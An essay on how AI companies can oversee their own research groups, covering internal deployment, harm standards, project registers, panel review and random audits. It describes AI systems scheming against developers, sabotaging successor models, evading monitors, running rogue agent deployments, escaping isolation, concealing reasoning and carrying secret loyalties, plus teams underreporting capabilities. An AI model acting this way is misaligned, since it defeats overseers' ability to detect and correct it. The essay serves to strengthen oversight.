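# Internal oversight of sensitive AI research: how a company can tell whether its AI team is acting against the public interest

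## Why a company may not know what its AI researchers are doing

Internal oversight of AI research means finding out what a company's own AI researchers are doing and stopping any work that would harm the public. A director can learn what an ordinary department does from its accounts and the products it sells, but these reveal less about research at a leading AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Few people outside the research staff can understand the work, and managers keep much of it secret even from colleagues. Anyone outside the group who reviews the researchers' conduct therefore depends heavily on what the researchers choose to explain.

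### The research group and the people above it

A research group consists of the people who design, train and test a company's AI models, together with the AI agents they direct. An agent is a model set up to carry out long tasks, such as writing and running software, with little supervision. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any input. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the responses score better on some measure. At first the measure is usually how well the model predicts the next word of a text. Later stages often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Nobody specifies the resulting abilities in advance, so researchers discover them by testing the model and, quite often, by using it. Even an honest project plan may therefore leave out what a reviewer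 most needs to know.

Training and running models takes compute, which is processing time on specialised chips. Its natural unit is the accelerator-hour, one chip working for one hour. Compute matters for oversight because it is expensive, companies meter it, and a team needs it even when hiding the purpose of its work.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Staff use such systems to write code, run experiments and produce training data for later models. The internal versions often have fewer restrictions than the ones customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems that may have permission to change experimental code or start training runs. It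 also cites a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI generates about 90% of the company's internal code. A good part of a research group's work is therefore done by AI systems rather than by its members.

The group reports to its managers, and they report to the chief executive, who decides which lines of research get money and compute. The board of directors appoints the chief executive, can dismiss them, and has a duty to supervise the company as a whole. The owners, usually shareholders but at some companies also a foundation or trust, choose the board. Each level receives less detail than the one below it. A month of experiments may become a page for the chief executive and a line for the board, so whoever writes the page also determines what information can reach the board in that line.

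### Why so little of the work is visible

How long a model stays inside the company varies a great deal. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, and then gave it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. Some models may never be released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and a debate about keeping future models for internal use only.

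In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives reasons to expect the gap to widen. Releasing a model takes legal work, safety filters and arrangements with cloud providers, which diverts effort from using the model to build its successor. Each release also helps competitors and may alarm the public. This argument rests on incentives, and companies still want revenue from customers. But the incentives Patel describes all favor keeping models internal, and they get stronger as models become more useful for AI research.

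Releasing an AI system helps oversight because outsiders then produce evidence about it that the company does not control. Users complain, academics run tests, journalists write about failures and competitors look for weaknesses. Internal use produces none of this evidence, as Kwon and Casper point out, so outsiders learn only what the company decides to disclose.

Commercial interests partly determine what a company discloses. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, saw extensive non-public material for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

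Security is another reason for secrecy. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a detailed account of how a company monitors its models could help an attacker, or a misbehaving model, evade the monitoring. They would send such details to regulators and trusted evaluators and give the public a summary. Both the commercial and the security reasons are legitimate, but a team with something to hide can also give them, so a reviewer can't use them to tell whether a team is hiding something.

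This kind of secrecy also applies inside the company. Stix and colleagues distinguish between internal models that all staff can use, models restricted to selected teams, and models restricted to a handful of leaders or, in the extreme case, the chief executive alone. Restricting access makes theft and casual misuse harder, but it also reduces the number of people who might notice that something is wrong.

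### The dangers Apollo Research described, and what has changed

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* in April 2025. The paper focuses on two dangers.

One risk is losing control of the AI itself. Suppose a company uses its best model to automate research, including the design of the next model, and that model is "scheming", which Stix and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It could plant flaws in its successors or weaken the systems that monitor it, while its visible work stayed excellent. Because of that work, the company would give it more compute and more permissions.

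Faster progress makes this harder to catch, as a calculation by Stix and colleagues illustrates. It assumes that better algorithms currently triple efficiency each year, so that after one year the same result needs a third of the compute, and that an internal model raises the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to a factor of 9. After *t* years, efficiency has then grown by a factor of 9^*t*, which reaches 3 when *t* = ½, so a year's progress takes six months. (Tripling the yearly factor only doubles the speed, because 9 is 3 squared.) This isn't a forecast, because it simply assumes that a model could achieve such a speedup. But if one did, a review committee that meets every quarter would have six months of progress, at the old rate, to review at each meeting.

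The other danger comes from people. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the company's next model and gradually turns it to personal ends, which could extend to trying to overthrow an elected government. Schemes on that scale used to need many human helpers, any of whom might refuse or leave a paper trail, but capable AI workers would replace them. If the model's gains in capability came from better software, outsiders would see no new data centres to make them suspicious.

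Most of this was reasoning about the future, and Stix and colleagues admitted that they had no public evidence of what permissions internal systems had. They proposed measures including written rules on who may use which internal model and for what, tests for scheming before internal use begins, and a dedicated oversight board. A few months earlier, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* had made the related argument that a safety test just before release comes too late to prevent theft of the model, misuse by staff, or misbehaviour during training.

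The law has since moved some way towards them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to send regulators confidential summaries, normally every quarter. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must describe how they use their models, including in the development of other models. But Kwon and Casper found that neither state law provides for independent verification or defines the "extensive" internal use that is supposed to trigger some of the duties. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks, though they think the incentive to do so is weak because the filings leave a written record. That seems a little optimistic, since a written record deters understatement only if somebody can later compare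 it with the facts.

Outsiders have also gained more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR test the strongest models they used internally and gave it non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could make these deployments highly robust against countermeasures. Participation was voluntary, and any company, including one with worse results, could have dropped out without METR announcing it.

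Mills attributes the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to unreleased models, and Mills's sources describe internal models that conceal or misrepresent their reasoning. Real events now support the worry about control, though nothing as extreme as Apollo's scenario has happened. The scenario of the ambitious executive remains hypothetical, which is only mildly reassuring because an executive who carried it out competently would leave little for the public to see.

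### Three ways oversight fails

Oversight can fail because the company does not know that a project exists, misjudges it, or judges it correctly but does nothing. Each failure needs a different remedy, and money spent on the wrong remedy is largely wasted.

An imaginary AI developer, called the example company here, runs 1,000 research projects and uses 100 million accelerator-hours a year, an average of 100,000 per project. These invented numbers keep later calculations simple. Six of the company's researchers spend 200,000 accelerator-hours, or 0.2% of the total, training a model to change people's political opinions in conversation without their noticing, and the model does this alarmingly well.

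Suppose first that the six never entered the work in the company's project register and charged the compute to an approved customer service project, so the company does not know about the work. Appointing the world's best persuasion experts to its safety committee would not help, because the committee would never see the work. The company needs ways to search for such work, such as comparing compute records with the register, and staff who feel able to report what they have seen. The rogue deployments METR describes are a stranger version of the same failure, in which even the six researchers might not know.

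Now suppose that the six did register the project and attached their results, but the committee mistook the persuasion scores for a measure of pleasant conversation and approved the work. The company knows about the project but has misjudged it. A more thorough search wouldn't help, because the committee already has the file. The company needs a clearer standard of harm and reviewers who can read the results. Even competent people with much the same evidence can disagree about whether a model has crossed a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

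Finally, suppose that the committee understood the results perfectly and recommended stopping, but the chief executive let the project continue because a competitor seemed close to the same thing. Better detection or expertise would not help, because the company lacks someone who can stop the project and does not answer to the chief executive. Some employees at leading developers told Mills that they fear executives will put profit ahead of safety in this way, though their fear does not prove that it has happened. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company may hold back even when that puts it at a disadvantage, and pointed to delays in training a recent model to allow for more security work.

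These cases look alike from outside because in each one a harmful project ran and nobody stopped it. A reviewer can tell them apart by finding out when someone who could stop the project first received an accurate description of it, whether that person understood it, and what they did next.

### Who is asking

A company is many people with different information and different interests, so some of them may know about a project that others don't. When six researchers disguise their project, they are misleading the company's executives. The chief executive could also mislead the board by ordering the persuasion model, keeping it off the register, and telling the board that the compute went on customer service.

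Ordinary security controls work much better against the disobedient team than against the executive. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies report on staff vetting, access controls and logging to address insider threats, which they treat separately from misbehaviour by the AI. By insider threats they mean employees or contractors who misuse their access to models. These measures are suited to stopping an engineer who copies a model's weights without permission. But an executive who orders a project has authorised the access, so the logs may show nothing irregular, and the executive may be able to dismiss the people who read them.

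The right source of information depends on who needs it. A chief executive needs to know whether the research group is being candid, and can demand records from any team. Some boards elsewhere have not known that a secret programme existed, and the chief executive may be part of the problem, so a board needs information that does not pass through the chief executive's office. One source is internal audit, which is independent of management, tests the company's controls and reports to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) makes the case for it at AI developers. Another source is outside reviewers, including embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Owners and regulators need to find out whether the board itself is checking on the research.

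A reviewer who reports to the chief executive can investigate researchers who hide a project from the chief executive, but would be investigating their own superior if the chief executive ordered the project.

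## Deciding what counts as harmful and which projects to review

Reviewers need to choose a standard of harm before they review any projects, whoever they report to. Otherwise, the team under review will suspect them of choosing one to fit the verdict. They could use the law, the company's published commitments, a list of forbidden projects, or an estimate of the expected harm to the public. These standards can lead to different conclusions about the same project. The example company's model for covert political persuasion is a good test of all four.

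### The law and the company's promises

The law is the easiest standard to defend, because courts can settle what it requires and no team can accuse the reviewer of inventing it. It covers fraud, theft of data, help with weapons, and false statements to investors or regulators, but much less of what is specific to AI research. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The persuasion model would probably fall outside this definition, because shifting a million votes doesn't injure anyone or damage property.

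The European Union's AI Act comes closer, because it bans AI that manipulates people without their awareness and causes significant harm. But it exempts research and development done before a system goes on the market or into service. The six researchers could probably build their model in Europe without breaking the Act, and the company would break it only by putting the model to use.

The law is not enough to determine what counts as harmful, because legislators can't ban something they have never heard of, and such things first appear in secret research. Some executives would disagree, and would add that a company which holds itself to a higher standard than the law will lose to one that doesn't.

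Published commitments often cover more of the research itself than the AI Act does. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the usual contents of developers' safety policies, along with testing schedules and internal and external oversight. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. A reviewer could therefore object under the framework to a project that would be lawful under the AI Act.

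Promises and legal duties are easy to confuse, partly because companies describe both in the same documents. OpenAI now separates them. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company meets legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond them (OpenAI, 2026). Reviewers need to separate them too, because a breach of the law may have to be reported to a regulator, while a broken promise will normally go to the board first.

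A reviewer can hold a company only to what it promised, and the promises are usually open to interpretation. The Preparedness Framework requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a highly capable model before deploying it, and honest people can disagree about what "sufficiently" means, much as METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether models had crossed a warning threshold. The company can also change its promises. Executives will reasonably say that a policy written for last year's models shouldn't bind them forever, and METR lists regular updates among the common elements of such policies. But if a company can drop a commitment as soon as it becomes burdensome, the commitment gives the public little protection. A workable rule is to judge each project by the commitments in force when the company approved it, and to make the board explain any later weakening in writing.

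### Forbidden projects

A company can also list in advance what its researchers may not build. Google's 2018 list, as Data Center Dynamics quotes it, ruled out "technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm", technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms.

Only some of these entries can be applied without further judgment. An engineer can usually recognise a weapon, but applying "overall harm" requires estimating the harm. "Principal purpose" is also open to dispute, because software that finds people in drone footage can guide a rescue team or a missile. The best entries name something with almost no legitimate use, so nobody has to weigh its benefits against its harms.

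Secretly loyal AI is a good candidate for review. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, describes a secretly loyal model as one that appears to serve its owner and users while covertly advancing the interests of one person or a small group. Someone who controls training could try to produce one by rewarding normal, helpful behaviour in almost every situation and different behaviour in a few rare situations that testers are unlikely to recreate. Because companies use models to help build later ones, a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty to its successors. Davidson and colleagues worry most about governments and armed forces coming to depend on those successors.

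If the list of harms includes secret loyalty, a reviewer doesn't need to predict whether the person the model serves would abuse it. The design itself deceives everyone else who relies on the model, and no honest customer has asked for that. Davidson and colleagues treat AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leader as a separate danger. That distinction is also useful in a review, because open loyalty is easier to challenge. A model trained to obey only the chief executive might be alarming, but if this is written in the training documents, the reviewer can take the matter to the board.

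The ban on hidden objectives, meaning goals that someone has trained into a model without telling its users or reviewers, needs one exception. Researchers who develop tests for these objectives must build small models that have them to practise on, so a complete ban would prohibit the research needed to enforce it. The company can allow this work if the team registers it beforehand, tells a named reviewer what the goal is, and keeps the model away from real tasks.

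A list of harms covers only what its writers thought of. Google's 2018 list had no entry for political persuasion, so a reviewer would have had to stretch the meaning of "overall harm" to stop the example company's project. Adding an entry against "manipulative AI" would lead to disputes over what counts as manipulative, because a team that builds tutors or sales assistants could point out that these are supposed to influence people.

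### Expected harm to the public

For projects that no rule covers, the reviewer has to estimate. For each way in which the project could hurt people outside the company, they estimate the probability *p* that it happens and the size of the harm *h*, and then add the products:

expected harm = *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + …

Only harm that the project adds should count, so the comparison is with what would happen if the company dropped it.

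Suppose two reviewers agree that the theft of a certain model would cause 10,000 deaths. One thinks the chance of theft is 1 in 1,000, which gives 10 expected deaths. The other thinks it is 1 in 100,000, which gives 0.1. If the company's limit is one expected death, they reach opposite decisions, and there may be no experiment that could show in time who is right. The arithmetic still helps a little, because they now know that they disagree about how hard the model is to steal, and a security engineer may have evidence about that.

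This standard is the only one of the four that clearly applies to the persuasion model, which was lawful to build, broke no obvious promise and appeared on no list. But it works only if someone includes the harm in the calculation, because leaving it out has the same effect as estimating it at zero. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes estimating the probability and severity of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Political manipulation is not among them, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as a risk that developers should assess.

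Research teams will dispute the estimates, and they will often be right, since they know more about the work. Their most tempting argument is that a competitor will build the same thing in six months anyway, so the project adds only six months' worth of harm. If every company argues this, they can all build the dangerous thing and record almost no added harm, while the public suffers all of it. Reviewers should still consider competitors, but they can calculate the harm with and without the assumption that one will build the same thing, and ask what evidence supports it.

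Benefits need similar care. A project may well do more good than harm, but the company and its customers usually get much of the good, while the harm may fall on people who never agreed to it. If reviewers total the benefits and harms separately, the board can at least see how much harm it would be accepting in return for the benefits.

In practice the standards work best when applied in order. The company first stops any project that is illegal or forbidden, whatever its benefits. It then stops any project that breaks a published commitment, unless the board openly changes the commitment. Finally, it estimates the harm the remaining projects could do.

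### What happened to Google's list

Google removed its list of forbidden applications in February 2025. In its new principles, it promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, defended the change in a blog post. They argued that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments with shared values should work together (Fortune, 2025). In a letter to Google, Senator Markey called the post's language vague.

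In effect, Google replaced a list of prohibited uses with a weighing of harms and benefits. A reviewer who opposed a weapons project in 2026 would have to argue about how much oversight is appropriate, whereas in 2024 they could have cited a line in the principles.

In April 2026, Google's staff learned that the company was close to letting the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models inside classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Fortune (2026) reports that nearly 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal. Google went ahead, and its leaders defended the work in a memo to staff. Workers at Google DeepMind in Britain then sought union recognition. According to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026), theirs could be the first union at a leading AI developer.

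On paper, the deal had some limits. *Google Moves Forward With Pentagon AI Deal Despite Employee Pushback*, which relays reporting by The Information, describes wording to the effect that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, with a qualification about autonomous weapons. "Not intended for" is much weaker than "may not be used for", and the difference might matter for the reason staff gave in their letter. According to Quartz (2026), the signatories wanted Google to refuse all classified work because harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

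Some of this disagreement is about facts, such as whether a supplier can tell what a customer does on a classified network. A reviewer could make progress on that question by reading the contract and asking which logs Google receives. But much of the disagreement is about whether arming a democratic government protects the public, and whether "lawful" is a high enough bar when legislators have passed few laws about AI in war. People who agreed on every fact could still disagree about those questions.

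A reviewer shouldn't treat a contested project as misconduct just because they would have voted against it. If the board chose the policy openly and the team followed it, the reviewer's job is to make sure the board has heard the objection. By the same reasoning, an employee's objection to a project, such as signing a letter against a military contract, isn't evidence of disloyalty.

### Conduct that counts against a team under any standard

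Some behaviour counts against a team even if its project turns out to be harmless, because it stops others from finding out whether the project is harmful. The clearest cases are giving reviewers false results and hiding a project from them. Less obviously, a team might split one large project into several small ones that each stay below the threshold for review, or pursue a new aim under an old approval. It might also test a model half-heartedly so that a dangerous ability doesn't show. METR's list of common elements includes a commitment to run evaluations in a way that does not underestimate what the model can do.

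This kind of misconduct is also much easier to prove than harm. A reviewer needs only two documents to show that the six researchers charged the persuasion model's compute to a customer service project, but would have to predict elections to show that the model endangers democracy. The false entry would still be misconduct even if every expert later decided that the model was harmless.

Mistakes are common, though, and if reviewers treat every wrong figure as a lie, people will soon tell them very little. Reviewers should look at whether the errors favor one conclusion and at what the team did after discovering them. Five errors that all make a model look safer are more suspicious than five where some make it look more dangerous. A team that corrects its own report before anyone asks has acted as it should.

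It is harder to distinguish hiding something from legitimately keeping it secret. Legitimate secrecy limits how many people know about a project, but it doesn't mislead anyone entitled to the truth. If a reviewer asks what a restricted project is for, "I can't tell you, but the head of security approved the restriction and can" is an acceptable answer, provided that the head of security really can tell the reviewer. It is not acceptable to say that the project is for customer service when it is for something else.

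The reviewer can check a few facts about any claim of secrecy without learning the secret. Someone outside the team should have approved the restriction, with a written reason and a date for it to lapse or be considered for renewal. The list of people allowed to know about the project should include at least one person who can stop the work and doesn't share in its rewards. The register should list the project, even if only by a code name and compute budget. A team that meets these conditions may still be doing something dangerous, but it hasn't hidden the project from the company.

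### How a declared project goes through review

A declared project is one the team has entered in the company's project register. The entry should state the aim, the people responsible, the data, the compute budget, the model the team will start from and the worst possible use of the results. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) advises research leaders to review possible consequences early, well before publication. By the time a paper or a model exists, the team has already spent the money and wants a return on it.

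Researchers will register their projects promptly if they can't start work until they do. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar rule for research grants at Stanford University. Applicants to a large AI grant programme had to write a statement about the risks their research posed to society and how they would reduce them, and the university withheld the money until a faculty panel from several disciplines had finished its review. An AI company can do the same with compute by giving a project no accelerator-hours until it has a register entry.

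**Sorting by risk.** The example company can't fully review 1,000 projects a year. If a panel of five spends four hours on each project, reviewing all of them takes 20,000 hours, or more than ten people working full-time for a year. Reviewing only the riskiest 100 takes 2,000 hours, or roughly one person's working year. Somebody has to choose those 100, and Partnership on AI listed sorting AI research by risk among the unsolved problems.

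Biology has the best-developed model. The US government's 2024 policy covers dual-use research, meaning research whose results could be used for harm as well as good. Its first tier starts from two lists, one of dangerous agents and toxins and one of nine kinds of experimental result, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. Work that matches both lists is then assessed for how serious its misuse would be. Research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic falls into a stricter tier, where the government department that funds the work must also review it. The scientist in charge first identifies which work falls under the policy, and a committee at the institution checks that judgment.

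An AI company could build a similar filter based on a model's abilities and access. For instance, it might send a project to the panel if the project aims to make a model better at persuasion, hacking, biology or evading monitors, or if it gives a model permission to change the company's own systems. The company should also send the panel every project restricted to a need-to-know list, because fewer colleagues will be watching those.

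Both versions initially rely on the researcher's own description. Partnership on AI acknowledged that institutional policies depend on accurate information from researchers, who know their own work best. If the six researchers register their model as "improving conversational quality", a filter based only on the stated aim will pass it. A second person should therefore sort the projects, using the planned tests as well as the stated aim. For example, if a team plans to measure changes in voting intention, its project is probably not for customer service.

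**Panel review.** In its first year, the Stanford panel considered 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller ones. It asked the researchers on all six large projects and ten of the smaller ones to discuss their plans further. The problems it raised most often were harm to minority groups, failure to involve the people affected, dual use, and unrepresentative data. In a survey afterwards, 58% of the researchers who responded felt the review had influenced the design of their project, and all respondents were willing to go through it again.

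These results are encouraging, but the sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval around the 58% runs from 37% to 77%. Bernstein and colleagues also measured what researchers thought of the process, not whether the research did less harm. Stanford's experience suggests that honest researchers will accept a review and often improve their plans because of it. Because the applicants had little reason to hide anything, it provides very little evidence about how dishonest researchers would respond.

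Google DeepMind has reviewed its own projects internally for years. Its Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, and a separate AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from future systems. The Next Web (2023) described DeepMind's internal review committee as a mix of machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers, and safety, security and policy specialists, who could recommend changes to research areas or ask for outside consultation on a project.

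The council has a sensible mix of skills, but it judges projects against principles that Google can rewrite, as it did in 2025. The chief operating officer and the vice-president for responsibility chair it. Its place in the company also matters. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that Google decided to move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into the part of the company that handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared that this would make the team less independent and less able to identify risks in new models. Moving reviewers away from the researchers they judge could in principle make them more independent, but a lobbying department has its own reasons to prefer favourable findings.

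A panel can also get the answer wrong even when it has the right people and all the facts. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published extracts from an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. It permitted them to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations and to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the examples about children erroneous, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. US senators and a large group of state attorneys general condemned the company.

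The reviewers had the text of the rules in front of them. One plausible explanation for why they didn't object is that people who spend months making fine distinctions between permitted and forbidden chatbot replies lose their sense of which replies are acceptable. A panel member from outside the company, or a parent with no stake in the product, might have objected on the first reading. A panel can also ask whether it would be willing to defend its decision if a newspaper printed it word for word. This test can be wrong, because the public sometimes condemns useful research, but anyone who would be ashamed to see an approval in print should at least say why before signing it.

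Most risky projects should be approved with conditions. In dual-use biology, the institution and the scientist draw up a plan to reduce the risk, which the funding agency must approve. The plan may change the experiment, tighten security or limit what the scientist publishes. At the example company, a panel that understood the persuasion project might let the team measure how persuasive existing models are, but forbid it to train models to be more persuasive and require it to keep the results on a restricted server.

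A condition is useful only if someone can tell when the team breaks it and can then act quickly. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The fullest public account outside the company is in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job ran for two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI has since built a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It acts on the system that runs the model, so it works even if the researchers' own program has no stop function.

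A project needs a new review when its aim changes. For example, a team that gets approval to measure how persuasive a model is may discover a training method that doubles its persuasiveness, and the obvious next experiment falls outside what the panel approved. In dual-use biology, scientists have to keep assessing their work as it proceeds, because an apparently harmless experiment can produce a dangerous result. The company should write down triggers for a new review that someone outside the team can check. If it only asks the team to report important changes, the people deciding what is important will be the ones who want to continue. The team might have to return to the panel when it moves from measuring an ability to increasing it, uses 50% more compute than the panel approved, or gives the model to people outside the project.

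OpenAI's new procedure requires a model to pass a safety review before it enters a new stage, a trigger that is hard to miss. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, defines three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞 describes the safeguards at each stage. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Before staff can use the model for ordinary work, where it may reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, it must pass tests of how it behaves and how easily others can monitor it. Some of these tests replay records of earlier coding work to see what the new model would do. Before release, the model undergoes more safety evaluations and, if it is among the most capable, testing by outsiders. The reviews cover the safeguards as well as the model.

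This is an improvement on reviewing a model only before release. But the review is triggered when a model goes to a wider group of users, which a harmful project may never need. The persuasion model could do its damage at the research stage, with six users, and never come up for either review. A proposal in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, would help. The paper calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It describes full safety cases, which are comprehensive arguments from evidence about risk, as something OpenAI is still working towards. Even under this proposal, a small project that uses 0.2% of the compute might not count as a frontier run.

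Who makes the final decision also matters. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. According to the account of the new procedure, the advisory group may check decisions at each stage, again with oversight from a board committee. If the reviewer's concern is about the leadership, that committee can be an effective check only if it learns about rejected recommendations promptly and from someone outside the leadership.

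The rules for reviewing research can change at short notice. On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 biology policy took effect, President Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly work that makes a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, and violators could lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement, so institutions had to review research under rules the government had already decided to change. The order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which the existing policy largely did not cover. AI companies are in a similar position because they can start research without a government grant. A company that wants its review process to outlast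 a change of policy or chief executive should have the board adopt the rules, and should keep a copy of the version that applied to each approval.

### Reopening projects at random

When a company sorts projects by risk, most don't get a full review, and a team that understands the filter can describe its work in a way that gets it through. To guard against this, the company can reopen some projects at random, including ones the filter marked as safe, and examine the original results instead of the team's summary.

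If the example company reopens 100 of its 1,000 projects, a single harmful project has a 10% chance of being among them. With three harmful projects, the chance that the sample misses all of them is

(900/1000) × (899/999) × (898/998) ≈ 0.73,

so the chance of opening at least one is about 27%. The same calculation gives the other figures.

| Projects reopened | One harmful project | Three harmful projects | Ten harmful projects |
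|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 200 | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| 300 | 30% | 66% | 97% |

A reviewer can open a harmful project's file and not recognise the harm. If the reviewer recognises a harmful project only half the time, the 10% falls to 5% and the 27% to about 14%. A better reviewer can therefore help as much as a larger sample.

If a company reviews a random sample of 100 of the 1,000 projects and finds none harmful, it can be fairly confident that harmful projects are not common. It can't conclude that there are none, and one may be enough to do great damage. Even if 28 of the 1,000 projects were harmful, the sample would include none of them about 5% of the time.

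The odds of finding a harmful project improve if the reviewer has some idea where to look. Suppose the project is among 250 that passed as low-risk but used an unusually large amount of compute. Reopening 100 of those at random gives a 40% chance of finding it. But if the whole sample comes from that group, a team that learns the rule will keep its compute down. It makes sense to take most of the sample from the high-compute group and the rest from all the other low-risk projects, so that any of them could be reopened.

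Random checks may also deter harmful work. The six researchers can't know whether the reviewer will pick their project, and the chance that it is picked at least once grows the longer it runs. If each project has a 10% chance of review each year, that cumulative chance passes one half in the seventh year. That is slow for a field in which a model can be obsolete within months, so the company would do better to draw a smaller sample every month than a large one every year.

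All of these figures hold only if the harmful project is in the register. The reviewer cannot draw a project that the team never declared, however many files they open.

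## What a reviewer needs to know to judge a research group

Even when a harmful project is in the register, its file rarely contains everything a reviewer needs to judge it. Reviewers need to know six things: what the experiments could produce, what else the company is working on, what the work costs, what competitors and the public already know, who decided on the project and who gains from it, and what the team is trying to do.

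An invented project shows how much each of these can change the verdict. A team at the example company registers a plan to "shorten models' written reasoning to cut running costs". Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which takes compute. A reviewer who knew only the stated aim would quickly approve the project.

### Results, projects and spending

A reviewer needs enough technical knowledge to understand what the experiments could produce, including results nobody wanted. The evidence is in the test scores, the training records and the model itself, all of which the research group controls. The group also chooses the tests, and that choice can mislead a reviewer even when the group reports the scores honestly. For example, once models get nearly every question on a test right, the test can no longer show further gains in ability. A reviewer without technical knowledge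 has to accept the group's choice of tests, and will tend to judge the project by its aim.

A technical reviewer would know that the example company's monitoring software looks for signs of misbehaviour in the model's written reasoning, so shorter reasoning gives it less evidence. They would ask the team to plant 200 examples of misbehaviour and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches 180 with the old model and 120 with the new one, the share it misses has risen from 10% to 40%, and a project that seemed routine needs a safeguard.

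The reviewer also has to know what other work the company is doing. Most of the evidence for this is in the project register, code and supplier contracts, and managers control access to them. Each team describes only its own work in the register, so a danger that arises from two projects together may not appear in either entry. People also leave out work they consider routine.

Anthropic made an omission of this kind, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). For 11 months, filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 had not considered these platforms,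 and in August the company revised its estimate of the February risk from very low to low. It searched the old conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but said the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely. For the February report, Anthropic needed a complete list of the places where people used its models, not more expertise in biology.

At the example company, the register shows that a second team plans to let the new model edit training code next month, with the same monitor as the main safeguard. The company approved the two projects separately. A reviewer who saw both entries would block the handover immediately, although the research could continue in isolation.

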